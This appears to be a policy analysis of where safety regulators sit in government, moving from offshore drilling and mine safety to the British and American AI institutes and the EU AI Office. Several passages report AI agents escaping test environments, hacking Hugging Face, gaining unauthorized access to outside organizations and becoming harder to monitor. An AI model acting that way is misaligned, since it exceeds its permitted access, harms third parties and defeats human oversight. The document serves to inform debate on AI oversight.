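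Separation did not quickly make the new bureau competent either. In 2016, GAO reported that BSEE had still not fixed weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement that reviewers had identified after the disaster. After BSEE took more than 180 actions, GAO later concluded that it had met all the criteria for restructuring, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. Good management may have mattered more than the new structure, which was already several years old by then.

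There was little early sign that harm had fallen. A document published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee lists eight losses of well control in 2013 and seven in 2014, about the same rate as before the disaster. These counts are small, and many of the new rules were recent.

### Carrigan's explanation of the offshore case

Carrigan doubts that revenue collection weakened safety, because the revenue and offshore groups had little to do with each other. In 2008, 56% of the service's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and almost none in Louisiana, where 69% of its engineers and investigators worked. Congress and its auditors mostly criticized the revenue group, while the offshore group won awards, which suggests that if either task suffered for the sake of the other, it was revenue collection.

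Critics had also pointed out that the service could keep some of the rent companies paid on their leases. Because this rent came from leases that were not yet producing oil, it would, if anything, have given the service a reason to delay drilling rather than rush it.

Conflict between leasing and safety was more plausible because the same division handled both, and its staff worked closely together. Carrigan does not rule out that leasing weakened safety, but attributes the balance between them mainly to politicians. In the mid-1990s, Congress reduced royalties to encourage deepwater drilling. In 2006, it ordered the service to offer more than eight million acres in the Gulf within a year. Budget increases went mostly to leasing and the search for oil, and Congress held no hearings focused on offshore safety. Opinion polls also showed growing support for energy production. A separate safety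 regulator would have faced the same pressures from Congress and the public.

This account is convincing about the service's priorities but less so about the conduct of some of its staff. Employees in the Lake Charles district office accepted meals, sports tickets, and hunting and fishing trips from companies. A supervisor in the Gulf region who had accepted such trips from a drilling company wrote a letter supporting its $90 million insurance claim, though no politician had asked for the letter. One employee explained that inspectors had grown up in the same towns as the oil workers and had worked on the same platforms. A new agency in Washington would not have changed this.

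A separate safety agency could still have helped if its head had been willing to object publicly to the pace of leasing. Carrigan accepts that such an agency might be better protected from pressure but warns that politicians could have attacked it for defying them.

### The transfer of US mine safety

The US Interior Department used to enforce mine safety laws while also encouraging mineral production. In 1973 it moved enforcement into a separate administration, still within Interior. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 transferred enforcement to the Labor Department, where the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) opened in March 1978. The Senate committee behind the bill argued that Interior's interest in production conflicted with protecting miners, and that the Labor Department had no such conflict.

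The Act also strengthened the law, but much less for coal mines than for other mines. A 1969 law already required fines for coal mine violations and at least four inspections a year of each underground coal mine. Metal mines and quarries were under a weaker law without civil fines. Changes in coal mine enforcement therefore come closer to showing the effect of the move alone.

Coal deaths fell from 260 in 1970 to 132 in 1973, while Interior was enforcing the 1969 law. There were 139 deaths in 1977, the last full year before the transfer, and 106 in 1978, when a strike closed many mines for almost three months. Deaths then rose to 144 in 1979 and 153 in 1981. In non-coal mines, where the legal change was larger, deaths fell from 136 in 1978 to 84 in 1981, though they had also been falling earlier in the decade. These raw counts do not adjust for the number of miners, but they are hard to reconcile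 with a large effect from the move and fit better with an effect from stronger powers.

Research on coal mining supports the same conclusion. In a 1980 article, the political scientists Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford credited the 1969 law with substantially reducing the death rate, even though the department enforcing it had an interest in production. No good study appears to isolate the effect of the 1977 transfer on deaths or penalties.

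MSHA also did not successfully use one of its strongest new powers against any mine until 2011, a year after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The 1977 Act allowed it to put a mine with a pattern of serious violations under much stricter rules, which let inspectors clear the affected area after each new serious violation. Fines did increase after Congress raised the maximum in 2006, when MSHA had been in the same department for 28 years.

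### Carrigan's test of 144 agencies

Carrigan also compared 144 US federal agencies using scores from the White House budget office, which graded about 1,000 government programs between 2002 and 2008. The study took the part of each grade that measured whether a program met its goals and combined these parts into a single score from 0 to 100 for each agency.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
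|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

With controls for funding and for differences between departments, agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 9.5 points lower. Most other combinations, such as research with grants, had no clear effect. Regulation therefore seems difficult to combine with other work.

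But these agencies were about as weak at their other work (48.2) as at regulation (49.0). If officials put their effort where results are visible, as one theory holds, promotion should do well while enforcement suffers. The averages do not show this, though they could hide it if some agencies neglected regulation and others neglected their other duties. Confusion may be another cause. Staff at the combined agencies were less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but this explained only part of the gap. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* suggests that agencies struggle mainly when their programs require conflicting attitudes toward the same people or companies, as when an official has to both help a company and inspect it.

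The scores are a poor measure of how strictly agencies enforce rules because they depend on the goals each program set, and a program's goal might be to issue permits faster. They may also reflect politics, since agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher under President George W. Bush. The difference in reputation between a department like Labor and one like Interior corresponded to about 11 points, more than the effect of combining duties.

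The larger problem for choosing a ministry is that Carrigan classified agencies by their own programs, not their parent departments'. Japan's old nuclear agency would probably have counted as only a regulator, even though its ministry promoted nuclear power. The study is therefore evidence against giving one agency both jobs, but it is not much evidence about putting a safety agency inside a ministry that promotes the industry.

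### What disasters can hide

Investigators look closely at a regulator's structure after a disaster but rarely when nothing has gone wrong. This can make a common arrangement look dangerous. Suppose 40 regulators also promote their industry, 10 do not, and each has a 10% chance of a disaster. On average, four disasters will happen under the first group and one under the second. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that 80% happened under regulators with a promotional duty, even though the duty did not affect the risk.

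Reforms after a disaster also tend to look successful, because the next few years will probably be better whatever the government does. Disasters still happen under separated regulators. In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident happened five years later under the new, independent regulator. The Upper Big Branch mine, whose safety regulator had left the Interior Department 32 years earlier, exploded 15 days before Deepwater Horizon.

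These objections weaken some of the three cases more than others. The evidence from Japan is reasonably good because the inquiry documented how regulators gave in to the industry, and the new authority has made decisions that cost companies heavily. The offshore evidence is weak because penalties remained rare after the split and politicians had strongly encouraged drilling before it. The mining case supports stronger laws more than it supports moving the regulator.

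Reorganizations that did not follow a disaster would be more informative, and the offshore regulator has just gone through one. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order signed on 10 July 2026, put leasing and safety back into one bureau. The department argued that two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that company failures, not the structure of the old service, had caused Deepwater Horizon. It also wanted the merged bureau to support the administration's goal of "energy dominance". Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists said the merger undid important reforms.

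The order keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. But according to Carrigan, revenue collection did little to weaken safety, and leasing and safety were more likely to conflict. Carrigan also expected that separating leasing from safety would cause coordination problems, so the merger could have benefits.

The existing regulations stay in force, so the merger's effect on enforcement is easier to isolate than that of the 2011 change. Researchers could compare surprise inspections, shutdown orders and rejected penalty recommendations before and after the merger, relative to the number of active rigs and platforms. They would still have to account for the administration's desire for more drilling, which might have weakened enforcement even if the two bureaus had stayed separate.

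## The British and American AI institutes and their move toward the center of government

Britain moved its AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Like the merger of the American offshore bureaus, the move did not follow a disaster under the old arrangement. In the United States, officials from the equivalent center in the Commerce Department have recently had to report informally to the White House as well. Neither body has enforcement powers, so we can't judge either move by counting penalties. It makes more sense to look at what a testing body needs to be useful: money, skilled staff, access to models, freedom to publish, and a government that acts on its findings.

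### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British institute began in April 2023 as a £100 million taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created that ministry two months earlier to help make Britain a science and technology "superpower" by 2030, according to Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. In line with that goal, part of the taskforce's original job was to help Britain build and adopt AI.

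In March, the government had described large language models mainly as an opportunity, but ministers talked more about safety and risk once the taskforce existed. At a House of Lords hearing later that year, the committee's chair told the AI minister that people had noticed a shift in strategy, according to the UK Parliament transcript. This shift followed the creation of a taskforce inside a ministry set up to promote technology, although Sunak's own interest in the subject may explain both the taskforce and the shift. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to Sunak as well as to the technology secretary, so the group had direct access to the prime minister three years before its successor moved to the Cabinet Office.

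Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Companies at the summit made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models before release. In 2024, however, a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for these tests. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

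In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee warned of the risk of regulatory capture, because developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. It asked for stronger governance and transparency in both the science ministry and the institute, but did not show that any company had already captured either body.

In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The ministry was now seeking help with economic growth from a company whose models its own institute tests.

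The new name suggested a narrower job than the old one. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that the government has generally taken AI safety to mean preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. "Security" usually brings deliberate attacks to mind. But the institute kept studying whether people could lose control of AI systems, the subject of its most prominent warning after it left the science ministry.

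### The transfer to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the science ministry within days. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital policy went to the culture department. AI policy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

When the institute left a growth-minded ministry, the work of promoting AI moved with it, so its new parent body is not concerned only with safety. The AI Taskforce, which aims to use AI for growth, belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which the UK government created to house Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The same office contains No. 10 North, a second prime ministerial headquarters, in Manchester, which took over policy on local economic growth from the Treasury. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds posts in both the business department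 and the Cabinet Office.

The move provides limited evidence about the effects of promotional mandates, because promoting growth through technology was a stated aim of the science ministry and is also one of the new center's. AISI itself has no legal duty to help AI companies, and it had none before the move. If its work changes, access to the prime minister, different colleagues, or events outside government are more likely reasons than a change in mandate.

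The official case for abolishing the ministry was that technology runs through every part of the economy and public services, so technology policy should too. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes a divided reaction. Gavin Freeguard, a former program director at the Institute for Government, a think tank, said the ministry had suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress, and had been too impressed by American technology companies. If that last complaint is right, the ministry's outlook may have been a problem that a move could fix. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, thought a quieter period in technology policy might be welcome, but that everyone working on it would now have to deal with three times as many people.

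Dunlop, who works at the Institute for Government, called the abolition a mistake. Reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, equalized salaries and lost working time are included, and the science ministry had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation. The ministry could also consider AI alongside other technologies. The AI minister now has to work across two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services and includes the government's AI incubator. Ball adds that one consultant who works with the government had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

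Some of the confusion lasted until at least the end of November, when AISI's website still described the institute as part of a ministry that had ceased to exist four months earlier.

The critics and defenders disagree most about whether the center of government can make other departments act. The Government Digital Service is the obvious test, because it started in the Cabinet Office in 2011. Ball attributes its early success to the Cabinet Office's ability to push reluctant departments, but Dunlop points out that the service struggled to transform government from that same office. Both can be right, because the service lost its strongest supporter in the cabinet when Francis Maude left his post in 2015. A body at the center may have a lot of influence while a senior politician cares about it and much less afterwards, as the theory of political control predicts.

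### Money, staff and published work

AISI seems to be better funded since the move, but the size of the increase is unclear. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the chancellor's October AI package included £120 million for the institute. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives the American center's budget as $10 million a year and calls this about one-eighth of the British figure. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or about £60 million.

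The £120 million could raise the institute's annual budget or only maintain it. If it is added to the existing budget over three years, the institute would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million, an increase of two-thirds. If it renews the existing budget for two years, annual funding would stay the same. The £500 million that ministers later mentioned is a different sum, which covers testing but also AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

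Even a large funding increase would be weak evidence that the move helped, because a science minister might have won the same money that year. The same package had £165 million for biosecurity and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, so the government was spending more both to address several dangers and to support the AI industry. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way to spread AI's benefits, help British AI firms grow, and keep the country safe. AI agents had also broken out of test environments that summer.

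There is little sign that staffing has changed. In October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred. The institute continues to publish, but in a somewhat different form. Under the science ministry, it released Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing models, and a Frontier AI Trends Report based on tests of more than 30 models. Since the move, ministers have given it a large part in preparing international technical standards for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It is due to publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards work brings the institute closer to diplomacy, which a prime minister's office can support better than a science ministry can, but it could also take researchers away from testing.

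Access to models is the best measure of whether the move gave the institute more influence, because the institute needs that access to do its main job. The early evidence is discouraging, since AISI lost access to new models for 17 days in September, two months after it moved to the Cabinet Office. The move may have helped restore access sooner, because a prime minister can call a president or a chief executive, but nobody has shown that this happened.

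### The directors' letter

On November 29, 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Their letter was published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors did not know how far the speedup would go, but one possibility was that AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They stressed their uncertainty but thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

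Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs on November 30. The transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows how quickly the warning became policy, or at least a statement of policy. Burnham set out four principles:

- People must stay in control of AI at every level and be able to intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
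- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risk.
- Governments and developers should direct AI toward good uses and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that Burnham had spoken two days earlier to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The committee is to both pursue AI's opportunities and manage it safely, which again combines the two jobs, this time at the top of government.

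This is the best evidence so far in favor of the institute's new placement. A technical body gave a frank warning about an uncertain danger, and the head of government repeated it in public within a day. However, de Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street, and Hogarth had reported to Sunak directly, so people from the institute could already reach a prime minister before it moved. Burnham also told the committee that conversations with companies and other leaders had contributed to the announcement.

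The letter also suited Burnham, who had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. It shows that the center of government will publish a warning that supports its own plans. We would learn more about the institute's independence if it published an inconvenient finding, such as that a government department was using an unsafe model or that a company the government was courting had misled the institute's testers.

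### What the Commons committee found missing

Twelve days before Burnham's appearance, MPs published a much longer list of problems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so party rivalry is unlikely to be the main reason for the criticism.

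The table sets each gap beside the closest thing the government had offered by the end of November.

| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest government commitment |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | AISI to publish details of proposed international standards |
| No legal power to get access to models | Companies offered AISI's help with evaluation |
| No independent check on safety claims | A principle that experts should be able to check |
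| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | A principle that people should stay in control |
| No proof of safety before release | None of the four principles requires it |
| No mandatory incident reporting | A principle of quick reporting, and a promise to consider a duty |
| No power to restrict or stop deployment | A principle that people should be able to intervene |
| Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | A principle that dangerous models should not reach bad actors |
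| Inadequate liability and compensation | Not among the four principles |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Not among the four principles |

Nothing in the right-hand column places a legal duty on developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and responsible. The cybersecurity bill will require serious attacks on essential services, such as hospitals, to be reported to the authorities within 24 hours, but it will not require a developer to report that its model escaped a test.

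The committee states that AISI is not a regulator. It praises the institute's voluntary cooperation with companies and wants the government to protect and strengthen it, but observes that cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must decide which risks and safeguards are acceptable, and that companies should not make that decision by default.

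These aims do not specify which body should have the power to stop a release. Giving it to AISI would combine advice with enforcement, which Britain has avoided with its national cybersecurity agency. The committee looks beyond a single agency and suggests that five approaches may be needed together: targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

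Some of the gaps would be hard for any British body to close. Most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's reach. Chinese developers also release many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. No regulator could recall these models, whichever ministry it belonged to.

The committee argues that people will not use AI unless they trust it, and that Britain could earn money by exporting its expertise in testing. If ministers accept the export argument, AISI or a future regulator could acquire a promotional mandate too, in this case to help British testing firms. Those firms would sometimes benefit from strict rules, since mandatory testing creates customers, but they would also have reasons to keep the developers who hire them happy.

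### The government's position

For months, ministers have said that they might legislate, but not what the law would contain. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed a July incident in which several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

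Narayan (2026) told the business committee on September 23 that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

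In that speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. The comparison supports spending money on expertise. But the four original inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's permission and impose fines, while AISI, which has many more experts, has neither power.

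Onwurah's letter raised a second problem, the industry ties of people around the prime minister. Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, including on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. The case shows that advisers at the center can have close ties to developers, so moving an institute away from an economic ministry does not necessarily move it away from industry. It is not evidence that anyone has influenced AISI, a separate body.

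AISI's move to the Cabinet Office also does little about harms outside the institute's remit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. The committee credited the government with important steps on national security risks, where AISI does most of its work. The Cabinet Office could coordinate the regulators, but the institute's transfer did not give it that job.

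### The American center and its two new names

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. President Joe Biden's administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Commerce exists largely to help American business, and NIST's mission includes making American industry more competitive. The institute was therefore part of an organization meant to promote industry from the beginning, although NIST had technical staff and a reputation for careful work.

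OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies and published the results. Companies joined voluntarily, and the American institute could not block a release.

President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Lutnick argued that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and serve as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. It would also help resist foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome to American companies. This last task meant that the testing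 body, like its parent department, had a mandate to promote the industry.

In its best-known report from the following months, the center found in September 2025 that agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were twelve times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The finding may be accurate, but a body with a duty to support American companies can more easily publish bad news about a Chinese one, so we can infer little from the report about how the center would treat OpenAI or Google.

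In 2026, the center was renamed again to match Trump's preferred term for AI, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The first renaming had already dropped the word "safety."

### Reporting to the White House

By November 2026, CAISSI had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story by Garance Burke. The administration had fired a new director within days of his arrival in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

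Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts should run such work. Others think that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it lacks.

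The order of events weakens the simplest version of the critics' argument. The center had stopped publishing by August, and in November the former officials described the White House request as recent. If the request came after the center stopped publishing, it cannot have been the cause. The April firing also seems to have happened while the center reported only through Commerce. Being in an ordinary department had not protected the center from political interference, which is unsurprising because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time.

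But the arrangement's informality is itself a problem. When an agency formally reports to an official, Congress knows whom to question about a missing report. If a White House adviser quietly asks for a change, the center's acting director may take the blame, or nobody may find out. A published rule requiring the center to release its findings by a fixed date, with any deletions marked, would reduce this danger whichever office the center reported to.

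On a more hopeful view, a testing center backed by the White House might get models sooner and keep them longer. Companies apparently listened when the White House asked them to withhold models from Britain, although it was using no legal power. But the center would then depend on the president's continued interest, and in September Trump was asking companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

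### Comparing the two institutes

The bodies now look very different, despite similar origins.

| | Britain: AISI | United States: CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Formal home | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Link to head of government | Formal and public | Informal |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Leadership | Two directors in post | Acting director with another full-time job |
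| Publication | Continues | Reports on AI systems stopped by August 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to punish | None | None |

Most of the differences in the table existed before the moves and cannot be results of them, so they don't show that a formal place at the center works better than an informal one. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in its first year, when both bodies were in ordinary ministries and the British one already had far more money. The American center's leadership troubles also began before the White House request.

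Britain's science ministry and the US Commerce Department both wanted their AI industries to grow, but the ministry's institute was well funded and published regularly, while the department's center was underfunded and stopped publishing. A ministry's interest in promoting AI therefore does not determine how its testing body turns out. The support of national leaders seems to matter more. Sunak made AI safety a personal cause and Burnham has taken it up again, while Trump's commerce secretary treated it as a cover for regulation. With only two countries to compare, however, other explanations could easily fit the facts. For example, American politicians may be more cautious simply because the companies are American.

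Neither case can show how a move toward the center of government affects enforcement, because neither institute enforced rules before or after its move. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency is part of the Transportation Department, and it has a stronger position than either AI institute because the law lets it set binding standards and order recalls.

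### Other homes for American AI oversight

Congress has considered several alternatives. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced AI. The following April, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney listed the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new coordinating body, and a new agency as possible homes for oversight. The group chose Commerce, and in December 2024 it introduced a bill to create a new office there. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Committees in both chambers had also approved bills to give the existing institute a permanent legal basis at NIST, but neither became law.

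In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which replaced their earlier proposal for an independent licensing body with an evaluation program in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, including code and training data. They could not deploy a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, so ten days of the minimum fine would equal CAISI's annual funding.

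The Energy Department has some advantages. Its national laboratories have very powerful computers and staff with decades of experience in secret work on nuclear weapons. They could test whether a model helps someone design a weapon without publishing the answer. CAISI would struggle to do much of this on $10 million and has to borrow expertise from other agencies.

But the department also promotes AI. It runs the Genesis Mission, a program started in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and it has offered federal land for data centers. It also absorbed the research and development side of the old Atomic Energy Commission, after Congress had separated out safety. Hawley and Blumenthal's plan would put AI safety in the department that inherited the commission's promotional role.

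Even so, the plan could produce much stricter oversight than CAISI does now, because it combines compulsory access with large fines. A company that ignored a request from the Energy Department would be breaking the law, whereas ignoring CAISI today only risks displeasing the White House. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

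## AI authorities that can impose penalties

The British and American institutes depend on companies' cooperation. Other authorities can order an AI company to change or stop a service, or seek a penalty if it breaks the law. The table compares seven of them, counting two Italian agencies as one.

| Authority | Home | Duty to promote AI | Main powers | Actions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | The European Commission's digital department | Yes | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; can restrict or withdraw models | Information requests to more than 30 companies |
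| China: Cyberspace Administration | Communist Party and central government | Limited | Can suspend services; fines under cybersecurity and data laws | Campaigns against AI products and content |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Is itself a ministry | Yes | Fines of up to 30 million won | Announced a grace period for fines until at least January 2027 |
| Italy: data protection authority | Independent | No | Can stop the use of personal data; fines of up to 4% of revenue or €20 million | Orders on ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek; two fines, one annulled |
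| Italy: cybersecurity and digital agencies | Under the prime minister | Yes | Supervision and fines under the EU's AI Act | Main rules start in December 2027 |
| California: attorney general | Separately elected | No | Up to $1 million per violation of the frontier AI law; wide powers under older laws | Demand that xAI stop producing sexual images; conditions on OpenAI's restructuring |
| New York: AI office | State financial regulator | Only to promote finance | Oversight and rules; the attorney general seeks penalties of up to $3 million | None, since the law takes effect in January 2027 |

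### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, which also supports Europe's technology industry. The office's own aims include competitiveness and economic growth, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Only two of its six units, compliance and safety, work mainly on rules. The others cover robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for social purposes. The office has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that the office's lead scientific adviser will support work on innovation and adoption as well as model testing.

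Since 2 August 2026, the office has had three main powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how they escalate:

1. The office can demand documents, such as reports on a model's risks and summaries of its training data.
2. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to source code.
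3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

Before the second or third step, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer promises to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. A case could therefore change a company's behavior without a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

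The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it got these powers. More than 30 companies received the requests, which mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of the models with the greatest risks had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August had been very cooperative.

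The most important inquiries concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

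Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

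The next step would be a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Both companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, but this evidently did not protect them from close scrutiny, even though the Commission had said that signatories would receive more trust and fewer requests.

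### The legal problem with the two cases

The AI Act generally does not cover research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, so the companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape.

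The Commission could reply in at least two ways. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that the incidents qualify because they involved Hugging Face, an outside company. This second argument looks weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and the companies had meant to keep their models contained. The first looks stronger, particularly if a company already sold a closely related model in Europe and had promised to manage its risks.

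An escape does not prove that a company was careless, because a public tester has had similar trouble. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten test runs of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. To be fair, investigators would have to ask what precautions each company took, how quickly it noticed the escape and what it did next.

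If the Commission loses on the exemption, that will be little evidence about the effect of the office's placement, since an independent agency would have had the same law. A decision not to bring the cases would be harder to interpret, because the reason could be legal doubt, a shortage of staff or political pressure, and outsiders would rarely know which.

### The argument over the office's independence

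The AI Office has no legal identity apart from the European Commission. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no formal independence. The Commission holds the power to fine, and its president and other members also negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the companies the office supervises are based.

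Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, argue that these roles conflict. Their best evidence comes from competition law. They report that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed officials to delay a fine on Google that the competition department had already prepared. They also say the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025, while the United States was threatening tariffs. If these accounts are right, the Commission's leadership can hold up a finished case for reasons unrelated to the law, and it could do the same to the AI Office's cases.

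This argument is about political control more than about promoting industry. DG CONNECT has reasons to help European AI companies, but the office's first cases concern two American ones. Leniency towards them would do little for European developers, though it could help the many European businesses that build products on American models. A case against Mistral, a French developer that the Commission would like to see succeed, would better test whether the mandate to promote industry weakens enforcement.

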